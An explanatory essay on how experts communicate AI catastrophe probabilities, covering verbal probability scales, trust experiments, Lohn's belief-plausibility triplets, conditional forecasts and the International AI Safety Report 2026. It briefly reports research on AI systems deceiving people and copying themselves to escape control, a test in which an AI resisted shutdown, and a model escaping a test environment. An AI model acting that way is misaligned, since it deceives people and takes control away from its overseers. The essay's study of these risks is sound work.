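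Official bodies define probability words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales on which "likely" starts at 60% or 66%, but ends at 90% for NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and at 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were. How people interpret a word also depends on how severe the outcome is, as *Verbal probabilities* notes, so "unlikely" may suggest a different probability for extinction than for rain. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that research consistently criticizes using words alone.

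Many organizations still prefer words because numbers can look falsely precise. Words also help authors who disagree to settle on a text, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. But readers may then never find out that the authors disagreed.

The climate panel's authors disagreed about Budescu's results. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one who thought the panel should consider the results carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and hadn't seriously objected. But people who misread "very likely" as 70% don't know they have misread it, so they have no reason to object.

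A number without words can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for people whose p(doom) is about a thousand times lower. The best-supported format is therefore a word and a number in the same sentence, such as "unlikely (about 10%), but a serious danger". The climate panel instead printed its numbers in an appendix, where few readers would look.

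### What a range costs

Experts may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They showed 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some readers of the unemployment text saw only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

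| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in its source. The verbal warning lowered both, though in a second experiment it lowered only trust in the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on Covid statistics with 10,519 people, in which a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source.

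The verbal warning may have done badly because it was vague. Readers who saw the range knew the estimate was within about 5% of the truth, while "somewhat higher or lower" could have meant almost anything. An expert who says only that a p(doom) is "very uncertain" could fail for the same reason.

These experiments used narrow ranges for present facts from official reports. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he varied the inputs. A range that wide could well damage trust more. People could also miss how much uncertainty it expresses, because van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling or halving the width of the unemployment range didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants noticed the range but seem not to have judged its size. An expert who gives "1% to 40%" should therefore add what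 the width implies, for example that the danger could be small or enormous and nobody yet knows which.

The expert also has to say whether the range describes one person's uncertainty, disagreement among many people, or the result of trying different assumptions. Otherwise, a reader could mistake "1% to 40%" for the limits of scientific opinion when it came from one philosopher testing his own figures.

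### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, who compared AI risk to a die with some of its sides hidden, thinks the problem starts with asking for a probability. He proposes dividing an expert's judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I).

Lohn explains ignorance with a murder case. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. This gives the jury 80% certainty that he is guilty. The other 20% isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. It counts as ignorance. With the three parts written as [C, N, I], two new measures and the ordinary probability follow:

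belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Belief is the strength of the evidence for something, and plausibility is whatever the evidence against it hasn't ruled out. Lohn's example is a die with one star and two blank sides showing and three sides hidden, which gives the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The belief in a star is 1/6, the lowest possible chance of one, the plausibility is 4/6, the highest possible chance, and the probability is 1/3.

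Two experts who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% could have very different triplets.

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Two experts may each put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%. The first claims to know everything relevant and finds three times as much reason to expect safety as catastrophe. The second finds the same three-to-one balance but has almost no evidence on either side. A policymaker who hears only "25%" from both can't tell that the second expert is nearly guessing.

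The method can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn's example is the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned experts, who gave a probability of 0.25, and its sceptics, who initially gave about 0.001. Their triplets could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively. If so, both groups would have had the same belief in catastrophe, and the 250-fold gap would have come entirely from the sceptics' greater confidence in the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this, and nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

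Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If neither knows how to assign the remainder, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32, because each adds evidence for it and neither adds any against it. If both instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst handles their disagreement. Dempster's rule discards the cases in which they contradict each other and rescales the others, giving a belief and a plausibility of 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, giving a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

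Lohn admits that such rules can produce paradoxes. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

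The triplets are also no easier to check than a p(doom). Lohn calls both kinds of number "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and says experts have had more practice at giving probabilities.

Plausibility could be an even worse number to put in a headline. Someone who knows nothing about AI has the triplet [0, 0, 1], and so finds catastrophe 100% plausible. "Expert finds AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible" would sound like near certainty, although the figure reflects almost complete ignorance. Lohn expects that such large numbers may lead governments to take stronger action, but if readers misunderstand the numbers, governments will be acting for the wrong reason. His two extra questions, about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it, are more useful than the arithmetic. An expert can answer them in ordinary words: "I'd say 25%, but I have very little evidence either way."

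### Rating the evidence separately

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence without giving a probability. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole ability and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. Any serious failing limited a study's result to "speculative".

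Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They mean that there is some evidence for it, with serious limitations, and not that the risk is low. But a newspaper could easily report that researchers find loss of control barely plausible. Lohn treats a catastrophe as more plausible when there is no evidence against it, while Uuk and colleagues keep the rating weak when there is no good evidence for it. A danger that nobody had studied would therefore be fully plausible on Lohn's measure and "speculative" at best on theirs. Plain phrases such as "limited evidence" or "few good studies" would avoid this confusion.

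Separate ratings make it easier to see what researchers know. Uuk and colleagues found seven assessments of deception, most of which agreed, but only two studies of self-copying, which reached opposite conclusions. More research could quickly change the picture for self-copying. The researchers also warn that their evidence comes from systems available up to the middle of 2025, which were a generation behind the best ones when the paper was published, so any statement about "current" AI needs a date.

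*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes growing evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities they would need to escape control, but distinguishes this from evidence that today's systems could escape. A report that an AI resisted being shut down in a test is evidence of the first kind. Journalists who make this distinction can report an alarming experiment without suggesting that a catastrophe is under way.

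### What happens if nobody acts

A p(doom) normally takes into account the chance that people will prevent the disaster, so it is a poor guide to whether they should try. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone were sure that a space agency would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but the agency would still need to deflect it.

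Giving separate probabilities for action and inaction keeps the conditions in the forecast. Suppose an expert thinks the risk from AI is 20% if governments do nothing new and 2% if they act, and sees a 70% chance that they will act. The overall risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. If the expert's warning then raises the chance of action to 90%, the overall risk falls to 3.8%. A newspaper that printed only the totals might report that the expert had become much less worried about AI, even though the 20% and 2% estimates hadn't changed. With those two estimates, a government can also see that acting would remove nine-tenths of the risk by the expert's estimate, which it couldn't work out from either total alone.

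"Nothing new" is hard to define. The same commenter noted that companies already try to make AI do what people want, because customers won't pay for a product that doesn't. It is unclear how much of that work would continue without new laws. An expert can make the condition less ambiguous by being specific, for example by saying "if companies test and control AI only as they do today".

### How an international report handles disagreement

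Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The report gives no probability of catastrophe. According to the report, expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", and some experts consider loss of control implausible while others take even human extinction seriously.

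Stating the conditions shows what the experts disagree about. For people to lose control of AI systems, the systems would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and access to places where they could do serious damage, and experts have different expectations about all three. Readers can then ask a worried expert and a sceptical one about the same condition, which is more productive than comparing 0.1% with 25%.

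But "varies greatly" is vague, because it could describe a profession that was evenly divided or one in which 95% agreed and a few people held extreme views. Bengio and colleagues could have added the spread of answers from a survey, along with the survey's weaknesses, without endorsing any answer.

The report presents four scenarios for the pace of AI progress to 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Progress stalls in the first and slows in the second, leaving AI as a useful assistant. In the third, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month, and in the fourth it matches or surpasses people at mental work in general. Each scenario has a precedent. For example, passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stopped getting faster, while DNA sequencing kept speeding up at an increasing rate.

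Presenting four scenarios together makes it harder to mistake one for a prophecy, as happened with *AI 2027*, but readers can still treat one as the expected outcome. Climate researchers used a scenario with very high emissions to explore an unlikely and dangerous future. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many experts, policymakers and journalists were treating it as what would happen if the world carried on as usual. The OECD calls all four of its AI scenarios plausible but doesn't say how likely each one is, so readers again have to judge that for themselves.

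The report gives a few conditional probabilities. It cites a pilot study of whether AI could soon allow six years of progress to happen in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues then write that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They don't specify which forecasters, but they presumably mean the superforecasters, since the other group started at 20%. Even careful authors can leave out the first qualifier, which is whose view the estimate represents.

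The report also shows how quickly a careful statement can become outdated. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI could do software tasks of about half an hour with 80% reliability. Bengio and colleagues wrote that tasks of several hours might be possible by 2027 if the trend continued, but by May 2026 METR had already measured a model at over three hours. In July a model escaped from a test environment. Anyone who quotes the report's judgement that "current systems" can't permanently escape human control should therefore say that it describes the systems of 2025, although the July escape doesn't prove that newer systems could.

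### Rewriting one estimate

Suppose a safety researcher, Ana Ruiz, tells a journalist:

"I think there's about a 20% chance that AI will kill nearly everyone by 2050, if in the next ten years companies build systems far smarter than people without better ways to control them. That's a guess, based on arguments and a few laboratory tests. Colleagues I respect would say anything from 1% to 60%."

Ruiz has included all six qualifiers. The headline reads "AI has 20% chance of killing nearly everyone, expert says". It gets her number and the event right but leaves out the deadline and the condition. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of companies building such systems without better controls, and almost no danger otherwise, her overall estimate is about 10%, and leaving out the condition doubles it.

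Ruiz could have said this instead:

"My guess is that building superhuman AI without better controls would carry a 20% risk of killing nearly everyone by 2050. My colleagues' guesses run from 1% to 60%."

An editor might turn that into "Building superhuman AI without better controls carries 20% risk of killing nearly everyone, expert guesses".

| Qualifier | First headline | Second headline |
|---|---|---|
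| Whose view | An expert's | An expert's |
| Event | Nearly everyone dies | Nearly everyone dies |
| Time limit | Lost | Lost |
| Conditions | Lost | Someone builds superhuman AI without better controls |
| Spread | Lost | Lost |
| Basis | Lost | A guess |

The condition survives in the second version because it is the subject of the sentence. An editor could cut the "if" clause from the first version and still have a complete claim, but cutting the subject from the second would leave an incomplete sentence. An editor could still cut "without better controls", but readers would see from "building superhuman AI" that the danger depends on what people choose to do. Readers who remember only the gist are also more likely to remember that the warning was conditional.

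Replacing "think" with "guess" doesn't make the sentence longer. It may make Ruiz sound less authoritative, but she probably shouldn't have more authority than a guess deserves. Journalists can still easily cut the deadline. She could make that harder by putting it first: "By 2050, building superhuman AI without better controls could..." But that makes the sentence clumsier, and journalists may rewrite it for that reason.

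The spread of estimates is the hardest qualifier to keep, because it requires citing other people's numbers. If Ruiz cares most about keeping it, she can leave out her own figure and say, "Researchers' guesses run from 1% to 60%." A headline writer then has to use the range or pick an extreme, and a reader who sees both ends will at least know that the experts disagree.

The event, the condition and the deadline belong in the same sentence as the number, because without them readers can take it for the probability of something else. The spread and the basis of the estimates affect how much to trust the number. They can go in a second sentence if necessary, though a friend repeating a conversation is more likely to drop that sentence than a journalist working from a written text. This advice is consistent with the experiments on retelling, but the rewritten sentence itself is untested. An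 experimenter could give the original and rewritten versions to different groups, ask them to pass the message on, and count how many people mention the condition.

### Whether careful wording buries a warning

Campaigners reasonably object that, if AI might kill everyone, a statement with six qualifiers could make listeners think nothing is urgent. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post on an online forum, applies the objection to dates. Forecasters usually give their median year for AGI. The post argues that, because the whole world is at stake, the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving should be both the headline and the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. It concludes from combined public forecasts that the 10% year was 2026.

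The argument is sound for preparation, since a town that wants protection from floods doesn't wait until a flood is more likely than not. A median also doesn't show how high the risk is in the early years. "50% by 2035" is consistent with a 10% chance next year or almost none.

The post's warning left out too much, and much of the discussion in the replies was about what the forecast meant. One reader pointed out that the forecasts it relied on counted a system as AGI if it could pass a mathematics exam, play an old video game and do a few other things, none of which would endanger anyone. The post's author conceded that a step was missing, and added that AGI would automate AI research and so lead to superintelligence. Another reader put the chance of AGI in 2026 at no more than 10%, and the chance of doom if AGI arrived also at no more than 10%, which makes the combined chance at most 1%.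 That would still be an alarming risk for a single year, but the headline's 10% was for AGI, not for extinction. A clearer event and an explicit condition might have left more room for discussing the danger.

Some hedges obscure a warning. "AI could potentially pose serious risks under certain circumstances" commits the speaker to nothing, because it would be true of almost any technology. "About a 10% chance of killing everyone, unless we find better ways to control it" includes a number and a condition, and it is much more frightening. People can also learn from the condition what would make them safer.

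A warning doesn't always need a number. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI experts signed in May 2023, but they call it "admirably blunt" and prefer it to what they see as a charade of quantification. The signatories could agree that the danger deserved attention without agreeing on its size, and readers couldn't mistake the statement for a dated prediction.

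When experts give dates, they can give both an early date and their median. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 10% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The first date is a reason to start preparing now. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, people can see from the second date that the forecaster thought this the more likely outcome, and that most of the danger may still be ahead.
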